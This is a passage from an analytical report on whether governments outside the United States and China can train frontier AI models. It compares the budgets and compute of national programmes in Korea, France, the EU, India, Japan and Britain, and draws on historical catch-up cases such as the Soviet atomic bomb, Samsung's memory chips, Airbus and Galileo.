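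In response, the government plans to start a second, larger project in March 2027. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in return for shares, and the participating companies must match the money. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won would provide 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest would buy training data. That is about $290,000 per chip, three times the price Leicht assumes for a Blackwell chip and its data centre. The budget may include years of running costs, or each "chip" may be a module with two processors.

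The project's stated aim is to compete with the leading Chinese open models, although officials call it a frontier project. The existing competition will continue, with more emphasis on industrial uses. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee that the government needs to say what it wants to achieve and by when, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

South Korea plans to put much more money into AI in general. Stan (2026) reports in *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* that the proposed 2027 budget includes about $16 billion for AI, chips and data centres. The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026) reports another $7.55 billion from a fund that combines state and private money. These sums may overlap, and nearly all of them are still plans.

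### Mistral and the EU

Europe's best models come from Mistral, a private French company. In October 2026 it launched Mistral Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, reports that Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026) reports that training took about two months. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, training would have taken about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as GPT-4 took in 2022 and a 25th of what Grok 4 took.

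Artificial Analysis gave the preview 38 points, ranking it 64th of 225 models, level with GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models. The firm had revised its index since August, so this score isn't comparable with those of the Korean models. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports that the preview was the best model from outside the United States and China but scored below open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The preview's best results were in cyber security. Saillofest (2026), in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, accordingly ranks France third in the world. In August, Ryu had ranked South Korea third.

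The country in third place is far behind the frontier. On the harder index that Artificial Analysis introduced in late October, Mistral Large 4 fell to 25 points while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. These figures come from Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news report.

Mistral is also modest in scale. It raised €3 billion in a September funding round, about what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one month of the third quarter. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reports that Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

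The EU's own plans are mostly for infrastructure. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for its planned gigafactories. The tender opened only in July 2026, so at normal European building speeds the first site is unlikely to be running before 2029. In October 2025 the Commission also announced a Frontier AI Initiative to bring European companies and researchers together, but without a budget close to Leicht's. Many of the EU's existing projects are small and specialised. Spain's 1HealthAI, for example, has $97 million for a supercomputer and support services in health research.

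### India, Japan and Britain

India has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country. The government approved about $1.25 billion for its IndiaAI Mission in 2024, and by early 2026 the mission's shared computing facility had 38,000 chips, all from American suppliers. It lent 4,096 H100s to Sarvam, a start-up that trains models for India's 22 official languages. Hospitals and schools are among the users, and Joshi describes patients in rural areas consulting doctors through WhatsApp. The UAE will pay for a supercomputer in India with chips from the American company Cerebras. Its advertised speed of 8 exaflops matches that of at most about 8,000 H100s.

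Japan has announced over ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) in funding for AI and chips by 2030, but much of it is for semiconductor factories. ABCI 3.0, the country's main public AI computer, has about 6,100 H200 GPUs. Chavez lists Japan, India, Germany and South Korea among the countries with projects that aim to train frontier models from scratch.

Britain has the £500 million Sovereign AI fund and Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with about 5,400 H100-class chips. Google develops much of its Gemini series in London, so Britain has more people with frontier experience than most countries, but an American company owns the results.

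India, Japan, Britain, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had no model that matched the best Korean or French ones. The Korean ministry described Motif 3 as the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China in August, and Mistral Large 4 held that position in October, so any model from those five countries that Artificial Analysis had tested must have scored lower.

### Compute compared with one developer

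If OpenAI's compute tripled again during 2026 and half of it still goes to research and development, the company's researchers now have about 2.6 million H100-equivalents. The table compares this with what national programmes have or expect:

| Programme | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's research compute |
|---|---|---|
| One Korean team, late 2026 | 2,500 | 0.1% |
| Sarvam's loan from the Indian state | 4,100 | 0.2% |
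| Isambard-AI (Britain) | 5,400 | 0.2% |
| ABCI 3.0 (Japan) | 6,100 | 0.2% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 9,500 | 0.4% |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| All of IndiaAI's shared chips | about 38,000 | 1.5% |
| South Korea's project from 2027 | 40,000–90,000 | 1.5–3.5% |
| G42 or Humain, sales approved in 2025 | 88,000 each | 3.4% |

The figures are approximate because India's chips are of several types and the Korean range depends on how one compares Rubin chips with H100s. G42 and Humain have approval to buy chips, but they may not have installed them and may not use them all for training, since both companies rent out computing power.

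Even so, the largest programme would have about a thirtieth of one leading developer's research compute. By the formula used earlier, it would lag the leader by about a year, provided it tripled its compute every year and used it as well as the leader does.

### Does the record show that spending fails?

A sceptic could argue that if spending were enough to reach the frontier, the UAE or South Korea should have come closer. The UAE has invested more than a quarter of Leicht's budget and still adapted a Chinese model for one of its flagship projects. After a year of state support, none of South Korea's teams could match a small model that anyone can download.

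Hardly any of the money in these national programmes went into training. The UAE mostly bought data centres and shares, and the Korean state lent each team about as many chips as OpenAI's researchers gain every few hours. xAI had raised about $22 billion before it released Grok 4. South Korea's new project has $3.5 billion, or perhaps $7 billion with the companies' contributions, and it would have to compete with much stronger models. No government outside the United States and China has tried anything like what xAI did, so the record of these programmes can't show that such an attempt would fail.

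The Korean case gives two reasons to doubt that a bigger programme would succeed, and more chips wouldn't remove either of them. First, the choice of team matters a great deal, since Motif beat SK Telecom and LG by 12 and 16 points with less than half as many parameters, and the government's rules removed the best team. Second, South Korea took about 16 months to conclude that its original target was out of date and to design a new project, which won't start for another five months.

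### The case for aiming below the frontier

Most states never intended to reach the frontier, and there is a good case that they are right. A government can rent the best models and keep an open-weight model on its own chips in case it loses access. Woodward and Rogoyski add that basic security failings still cause most successful cyber intrusions, so ordinary precautions may protect a country better than a national model. Joshi calls a similar approach "managed interdependence" and gives the example of a supercomputer in India. The UAE pays for it and American firms supply the hardware, but the data stays in India under Indian rules.

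Smaller national models can also be useful. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and its performance is well below the frontier. But the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout.

Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, estimated what such a model would cost Brazil or Mexico. They assumed a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the size of DeepSeek-V3's, and calculated how many chips it would need to finish in 90 or 150 days at 55% of peak speed. They then multiplied the number of chips by the price, adding 30% for other equipment and the cost of electricity. The total is $8–14 million with H100s at $33,000 each, and $19–32 million with older A100s, which are cheaper but much slower. All these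 options cost less than the $52 million that they consider affordable, and none needs more than 1.5 MW of power. Training for 150 days instead of 90 reduces the cost by about 40%.

These estimates are too low. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for V3, on chips with the same computing speed as an H100. Malagon and colleagues' assumptions imply only about 750,000 for a run a tenth smaller. At DeepSeek's efficiency, the 90-day version would cost around $50 million, almost exactly the study's limit, and the 150-day version around $30 million. The totals for Brazil also seem to leave out its 16% import duty, and the study doesn't count staff, data, buildings or failed experiments. If final training runs take as small a share of the budget as they do at commercial developers, a complete project might cost a few hundred million dollars, which many middle-income countries could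 still afford.

It is less clear whether national programmes should train a model comparable to DeepSeek-V3, because that model is two years old and much better ones are free to download. The remaining reasons to train one are control over the data, being able to inspect how the model was developed, and experience for local engineers. Adapting an existing model provides some of these benefits for much less money.

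The best reply to this case is that both of its safeguards can fail. Washington withdrew two frontier models for nineteen days in June 2026. Open-weight models depend on the decisions of a few companies. Chavez finds that Llama alone accounts for 14 of the 36 foreign base models that national projects disclosed. Meta initially kept its Muse Spark model closed, and Alibaba signalled that it might do the same with future versions of Qwen. Moonshot hadn't published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro when Artificial Analysis changed its index. Without that model, the gap between the best closed model and the best downloadable one was 26 points, according to Le Fil IA, rather than the 12 that Artificial Analysis emphasised.

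The case is also weaker for cyber defence. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that if a country's attackers use frontier AI and its defenders can't, the country would be like a poorly funded organisation with outdated systems. The Korean science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, gave a similar reason for the new project, writing that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI "could become far wider than it is today".

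This reply is persuasive for cyber defence and intelligence, but much less persuasive for schools or tax offices. It also does not support building a model a year or more behind the frontier, because the state could have downloaded a similar model and would still be exposed to attackers with better ones. A government that needs frontier capability for its defence has to negotiate access or spend far more than any of these programmes has.

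## Past cases of states catching up in other technologies

No government outside the United States and China has yet spent at frontier scale on training an AI model, but governments have often spent heavily to catch up in other technologies. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb four years after the United States, but its copies of IBM's computers fell further behind over time. The eight cases below include both successes and failures, because successes alone would make almost any strategy look good.

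### The Soviet atomic bomb

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan that August. On 20 August, Stalin made a small wartime research project the Soviet state's highest priority. The project had perhaps 1,000 people early in 1945. The historian David Holloway cites official figures of more than 600,000 in 1951, about half of them mining or looking for uranium (*David Holloway's Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the crash programme began and two years later than planned.

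Soviet physicists already understood much of the science. In 1941, two of them calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of fissile material. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory, also passed them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Yulii Khariton, the head of the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that they copied this design because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

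Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of Holloway's main book, reports that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies. *GREAT HELP GIVEN RUSSIA BY BRITISH SPY*, a newspaper report from November 1950, quotes the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission as estimating that Fuchs saved the Soviets one to two years. By these estimates, the project would have taken five to seven years without Fuchs, even with Stalin's full support.

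The worst shortage was of uranium. Chernyshev (2025), of Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov, reports that Soviet mines produced 7 tons in 1945, while the first plutonium production reactor needed 150. Soviet scientists sent to Germany in May 1945 found 100 tons there, and mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia supplied most of the rest. By Chernyshev's own account, about 73% of the uranium came from abroad, 250 German specialists took part, and the role of foreign intelligence before 1946 was paramount. This contradicts his description of the project as a success achieved in complete isolation and "without any assistance".

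American experts mostly thought the Soviet Union would need longer than it did to build an atomic bomb. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Gordin collects their forecasts. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, told Congress in 1945 that the Soviets might need 5 to 20 years. In September 1948, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. Groves correctly foresaw the shortages of uranium and heavy industry, but he underestimated how far Stalin would go to overcome them. The Soviet state used prison labour and stripped factories from occupied countries, which no democratic coalition could do.

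Gordin also points out that the forecasters often meant different things by having a bomb, such as a single test, a stockpile or a means of delivery. The distinction matters here because the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did but took about thirty years to match the American stockpile. By the end of 1949, according to Chernyshev, the Soviet Union had 19 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the Nagasaki type. The United States had produced about 950 kilograms and had 235 weapons (other counts are lower). Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the Soviet stockpile was perhaps a tenth of the American one through most of the 1950s. The Soviet Union did not try to match the American stockpile until after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and drew level in the late 1970s.

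The Soviet Union did better at keeping up with American progress in weapon design. The United States tested its first two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own three years later, apparently without stealing the key idea. A strong team that had caught up by copying could therefore solve the next problem itself.

The atomic bomb resembles AI in that the leader controlled an essential input. The American government secretly held 97% of the world's known uranium, but geologists found plenty more once governments started looking. Advanced chips, unlike uranium, have to be manufactured. Even a few bombs gave the Soviet Union some protection against a country with hundreds, but a few copies of an older AI model may give little against an attacker with a much better one.

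### Soviet copies of IBM computers

In 1964, IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. Soviet computers were mostly incompatible with one another, and by late 1967 the Soviet government had decided to build its own compatible family, called Ryad. Five Eastern European countries joined the project, some of them reluctantly. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) describes the decision to copy IBM as sound in principle, because it would save the cost of a new design and give Soviet users access to IBM's large stock of software.

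A senior Soviet planner spoke of making 12,000 to 15,000 modern computers between 1971 and 1975, and *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) gives a target of 35,000 Ryad computers across the Warsaw Pact by 1980. By August 1973, the programme was at least three years late, and the CIA expected output of only a few hundred machines in 1975. The Soviet bloc made somewhat over 15,000 machines in about three decades.

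Copying the design of IBM's System/360 didn't give Soviet factories the ability to build it. When the Ryad project began, they weren't mass-producing integrated circuits, and magnetic disk storage was at an early stage. The CIA thought the Soviet Union had probably obtained System/360 machines illegally, but noted that inspecting one doesn't reduce the work of getting from a prototype to mass production. At the official exchange rate, a mid-sized Ryad cost about $1.24 million, five times as much as its IBM counterpart.

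The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) found that Ryad's designers had gained more from IBM's technical documents than from its hardware. They were about seven years behind in the mid-1970s. The first Ryad went into production in 1972, seven years after IBM shipped its first System/360s. By then IBM had introduced the System/370, and the Soviet bloc began producing an equivalent only in the late 1970s.

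The CIA predicted that by the late 1980s Soviet users would have machines comparable to Western ones of the early 1970s, a lag of around fifteen years. Comparing this with the earlier figure exaggerates how much the gap grew, because the earlier figure was for new products and this one was for machines in use. Still, the gap almost certainly grew. In *Chip War* (2022), the historian Chris Miller blames the Soviet habit of copying Western chips, because the originals were out of date by the time Soviet factories had learned to make them.

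But some companies copied IBM successfully. Fujitsu, a Japanese computer maker, invested in a company founded by Gene Amdahl, one of the System/360's main designers. From the mid-1970s, both companies sold machines that ran IBM software and competed with IBM's best. They had access to good chips and to people who had done the work before. The Soviet failure therefore seems due more to weak manufacturing than to copying itself.

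The Soviet effort to copy IBM computers resembles a national AI project that knows the leaders' published methods but can't get their chips, a situation China's experience partly illustrates. The main difference, which favours the AI project, is that a government can download an open-weight model and have an exact working copy within hours, while a Soviet factory with a complete IBM manual still had to make thousands of reliable parts.

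### Japan's VLSI project

Japan had also tried to beat the System/360. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Launch of the large ultra-high-performance computer development project* (2023), the government put ¥10 billion into a five-year project to build a faster computer by 1971. IBM announced the System/370 in 1970, so the project's original target was nearly out of date a year before the deadline.

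In the mid-1970s, the Japanese government shifted its focus to memory chips. The most important type was DRAM, a computer's main working memory, and its makers measured progress by the number of bits a chip could store. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan describes Japanese companies as far behind American ones on chips of 4,000 and 16,000 bits. Then reports of an IBM plan for a new generation of computers reached Japan. Okuyama, president of the Japanese chip company Floadia, recalls the fear that IBM would have one-million-bit chips by 1980. At three years per generation, Japanese companies would have needed until 1988 to make them.

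From 1976 to 1980, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi, NEC and Toshiba worked together on very large-scale integration (VLSI), which puts far more components on each chip. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* describes a shared laboratory where company researchers worked alongside staff from a state institute. The researchers concentrated on manufacturing methods that all five companies could use, such as better ways of printing circuits. The companies then competed with one another to sell chips.

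Sources disagree about the cost. METI, Japan's economy ministry, puts the government's share at ¥29 billion, roughly $100–130 million at the time. CSIS's *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today* gives $300 million of government money, but that is closer to the usual estimate of combined public and private spending, around ¥70 billion. Another page from the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan gives a total of ¥110 billion. By the ministry's figure, the government contributed around half a billion dollars in today's money, similar to Britain's Sovereign AI fund.

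The results came quickly. Japanese companies took the lead in 64,000-bit chips at the start of the 1980s and were selling one-million-bit chips by 1986, two years earlier than feared. IBM had cancelled its plan in 1975, so the leader also advanced more slowly than Japan had expected. Miller describes tests by the American computer maker Hewlett-Packard in which the best American chips failed more than four times as often as Japanese ones. METI reports that Japan's share of the semiconductor market rose from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988.

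It is hard to say how much of this the project caused. The state telephone company ran its own chip programme from 1975 and was a large customer. The government also restricted imports of integrated circuits until 1974. The companies spent far more on factories than the project spent on research, and METI has an obvious interest in taking credit. The project probably sped up an industry that was already close to the leaders.

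The biggest difference for a state considering AI is its starting point, because Japan already had five large electronics companies that designed, made and sold memory chips. A government could pool research among its AI companies as Japan did, but ¥29 billion had such a large effect there because the companies could build factories with their own money. Few countries outside the United States and China have even one AI developer with comparable resources.

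### Samsung's ten years in memory chips

Samsung is the best example of a latecomer catching up with fast-moving leaders. The Korean company had made simple chips since the 1970s. In February 1983, its founder, Lee Byung-chul, decided to enter the DRAM market. According to Miller, he was prepared to spend at least $100 million. Samsung was then about four years behind the leaders.

*Imitation to Innovation* (1997), by the management scholar Linsu Kim, describes how Samsung learned to make memory chips. Several large chipmakers refused to license their designs to Samsung, but Micron, a small American company short of money, sold it a design for a 64,000-bit chip. Samsung sent engineers to Micron for training and hired Korean-born engineers with American doctorates and experience at American companies. It also had teams in California and Korea develop the same next-generation chip. The California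 team trained the Korean team while competing with it.

Samsung had a working 64,000-bit DRAM chip by the end of 1983. Prices collapsed in 1985, and it had to sell below cost. Its losses reached around $300 million within a few years, but the group covered them from its other businesses and kept building factories. Intel left the DRAM market in 1985, and many American companies followed.

The United States and Japan unintentionally helped Samsung in 1986, when the United States made Japan agree to stop selling chips at very low prices. This raised the prices all chipmakers could charge. According to Miller, American companies were also glad to support a Korean rival that would weaken the Japanese. The Korean government paid for more than half of a $110 million joint project to develop a four-million-bit chip. Samsung had caught up with the leaders by the next generation, and in 1992 it became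 the world's largest DRAM maker.

The gap therefore closed over about nine years, with the lag shrinking in nearly every generation. A state that wants to reach the AI frontier within five years would have to catch up in about half that time. It would also need a supplier willing to teach it. The closest equivalents to Micron are Chinese developers that publish their models' parameters and methods, but they are behind the frontier themselves, and a laboratory using their models would not get the in-person training that Samsung's engineers received.

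Catching up was also easier in memory chips than it is in AI. Each new generation predictably held four times as many bits as the last and arrived about every three years. Chips from different makers were nearly interchangeable, so Samsung could sell a good chip a year late by charging less. An AI model that is a year late has to compete with cheaper models that are just as good, including free ones.

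### Airbus

In 1970, American companies made nearly all the large airliners sold outside the Soviet bloc. France and West Germany founded Airbus that year to build a European one. Spain joined in 1971 and Britain in 1979. European companies had already built several jet airliners and were developing Concorde. The Airbus partners didn't try to make everything themselves, and their first airliner, the A300, used American engines.

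The A300 entered service in 1974 and hardly sold. Airbus went well over a year without an order, until it lent four aircraft to the American airline Eastern Air Lines for six months. Eastern ordered 23 in 1978. A consultancy working for the US Commerce Department estimated in 1990 that European governments had committed $13.5 billion to support Airbus, or about $26 billion with interest at commercial rates. The United States was in a trade dispute with Europe over these subsidies, so the estimate may be high. But even $26 billion is only about $70 billion in today's money, a little over half of what Leicht's project would spend each year.

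Airbus gained a technical advantage in 1988 with the A320, the first airliner with digital controls that send the pilot's commands electronically. Boeing's competing 737 was designed in the 1960s, and replacing it would have made Boeing's own best-selling product obsolete. Airbus first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after it was founded.

Leicht models the public ownership of his proposed AI project on Airbus, and would let the governments sell part of the company later if it succeeded. Airbus is good evidence that several European governments can keep such a company going through decades of disagreement, but weak evidence that they can catch up quickly or in a field where products soon become outdated. An airliner design can sell for 30 years, so Airbus could enter the market late and still earn back some of the cost. Airlines also wanted a second supplier to bargain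 with, while AI customers already have several.

### The Fifth Generation project and two answers to GPS

After Japan succeeded in memory chips, its government spent about ¥54 billion from 1982 to 1992 on a much bolder project, "fifth generation" computers that would reason by applying logical rules on specially designed parallel machines. The project built working machines and trained many researchers, but almost no one bought the machines. Ordinary processors had improved so quickly that special hardware was no longer worth its price, and AI researchers later had more success with neural networks.

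Japan tried to overtake the leaders with a new approach rather than follow theirs, and it chose the wrong one. Leicht sees a similar risk in national AI projects that try to avoid the cost of compute by finding a different kind of AI. He thinks they are unlikely to succeed, and that a developer with a lot of compute would probably find such an approach first.

Satellite navigation was a safer target. America's GPS became fully operational in 1995, and Europe and China both worried about depending on a service that the US military controlled. The European Union agreed to develop its own system, Galileo, in 2002. American officials had opposed it, but the two sides reached an agreement in 2004. A plan to share the cost with private companies collapsed in 2007, so taxpayers paid for nearly all of Galileo. It began initial services in December 2016, eight years later than planned, and cost more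 than €10 billion.

China started work on its system, BeiDou, in 1994, offered regional service from 2012 and completed the global system in 2020. Both systems are about as accurate as GPS for civilian users, and most phones now combine signals from all of them. GPS had improved only slowly in the meantime, so two late projects could match it.

The motive for building Galileo closely resembles the one that Fable 5's withdrawal created, and the project shows that allies can build an alternative despite American objections. But a navigation system is still useful if it arrives ten years late, while an AI model that late would be far behind the frontier.

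### How the cases compare

| Case | Starting gap | Money | Years taken | Source of know-how | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet atomic bomb | 4 years | No agreed total | 4 | Own physicists, spies, German specialists | Matched the first bomb; equal numbers took about 30 years |
| Soviet Ryad computers | About 7 years | No agreed total | Never caught up | IBM documents and machines | Fell further behind |
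| Japan's VLSI project | About one chip generation | ¥29 billion public, perhaps ¥70 billion in all | About 5 | Five experienced chipmakers | Led in memory chips |
| Samsung | About 4 years | At least $100 million planned; about $300 million in early losses | 9 | Micron's design, engineers from the United States | Largest DRAM maker in 1992 |
| Airbus | Americans held most of the market | $13.5 billion in public support by 1989 | 33 | European aircraft makers, American engines | Passed Boeing in deliveries |
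| Fifth Generation | New kind of computer | ¥54 billion | Never reached its goal | Own research | Working machines, few buyers |
| Galileo | GPS complete for 7 years | Over €10 billion | 14 to first services | European space industry | About as accurate as GPS |
| BeiDou | GPS nearly complete | No agreed total | 26 | Chinese space industry, some foreign parts | About as accurate as GPS |

Of the eight cases, only the Soviet atomic bomb project and Japan's VLSI project succeeded within about five years. The Soviet project depended on stolen designs and forced labour, and the Japanese companies were already close to the leaders. No state went from having no serious industry to matching a frontier that was still advancing in that time.

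Two out of eight is not a reliable estimate of the chance of success, because these are famous cases that historians chose to write about after they knew the outcome. Many failures get less attention, such as the national computer companies that Britain and France backed against IBM in the 1960s, neither of which caught up. Including more such cases would lower the success rate, though counting only projects backed by a truly national effort might raise it.

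A reason for each success is also easy to find in hindsight. Most of the successful projects had several advantages at once, so eight cases can't show which were necessary. The cases can still rule out some explanations, because a condition that was also present in a failed project was not enough for success.

### Fixed and moving targets

In these cases, followers did well when the technology they were trying to match was fixed or changed slowly. The Soviet Union copied one particular bomb, and Europe and China matched a navigation system that changed little. IBM's computers kept changing, and the follower fell behind. But Samsung caught up in a technology that was also changing, so change alone doesn't rule out success.

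How fast costs rise at the frontier matters more. An old rule of thumb in the chip industry is that the cost of a new factory doubles every four years, which is about a 2.4-fold rise in five years. At its recent growth rate, the cost of training a frontier AI model would rise more than 500-fold in five years. Even a few years of such growth would make catching up in AI much harder than it was in memory chips.

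### Equipment and teachers

Access to foreign knowledge helped in nearly every success. Samsung used Micron's design, Airbus used American engines, and the Soviet bomb project received information from the spy Klaus Fuchs. The Ryad programme also had a great deal of foreign information, but it lacked a reliable supply of good components. The CIA thought in 1973 that how fast Ryad could start mass production would depend largely on further Western help.

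Kim attributes such differences to what economists call absorptive capacity, the ability to recognise useful outside knowledge and use it. This ability depends on what an organisation already knows and how hard it tries to learn. Soviet physicists had enough to use Fuchs's reports, and Samsung developed it by hiring people who had done the work elsewhere. This suggests that hiring a few dozen experienced people early on could help a national AI laboratory make better use of everything it buys, including its chips.

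### Protected markets and years of losses

Protected markets are a less convincing explanation for catching up. Japanese chipmakers developed behind import restrictions, but Samsung sold most of its memory chips abroad, where it had to match foreign competitors on price and quality. The Soviet Ryad computers had the most protected market of all. Their customers had few alternatives, so factories had little reason to make the machines reliable. A government that forces its offices and companies to use a national AI model could likewise leave the model's developers with little reason to improve it.

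Sustained investment has a better record. Airbus needed government support for about two decades, and Samsung would not have caught up in chips if it had quit in 1986. Both could learn from their losses because customers kept comparing their products with the leader's. Money alone would not have been enough. The Soviet state supported its Ryad computers for longer than Samsung lost money on chips, but they did not catch up.

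### When a new technology helps the latecomer

Latecomers sometimes benefit when a change in technology makes the leader's experience less valuable. The Korean economist Keun Lee calls such moments windows of opportunity. In a 2001 study of Korean industries, he and Chaisung Lim distinguished three ways of catching up: following the leader's path faster, skipping some of its stages, or creating a new path. Samsung skipped stages by starting with 64,000-bit chips. Airbus partly created a new path with the A320's digital controls, while the Fifth Generation project tried to create one and failed.

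Lee also argues that latecomers do best in technologies where knowledge goes out of date quickly. Old patents and long experience then matter less, so a newcomer has less to learn. AI seems to fit this description well, since its methods change within months. His theory would predict rapid successes like DeepSeek's with reasoning models.

But a short cycle helps only a follower that can learn each new method soon after it appears and afford to use it. Lee and Lim found that Korean companies caught up more easily where the direction of progress was predictable, as it was in memory chips. AI developers can predict fairly well what more compute will achieve, but not which new method will matter next. So far the leaders have introduced most of the important changes. They also have the compute to adopt a rival's idea quickly, whereas Boeing answered the A320 by updating the 737 instead of designing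 a new plane.
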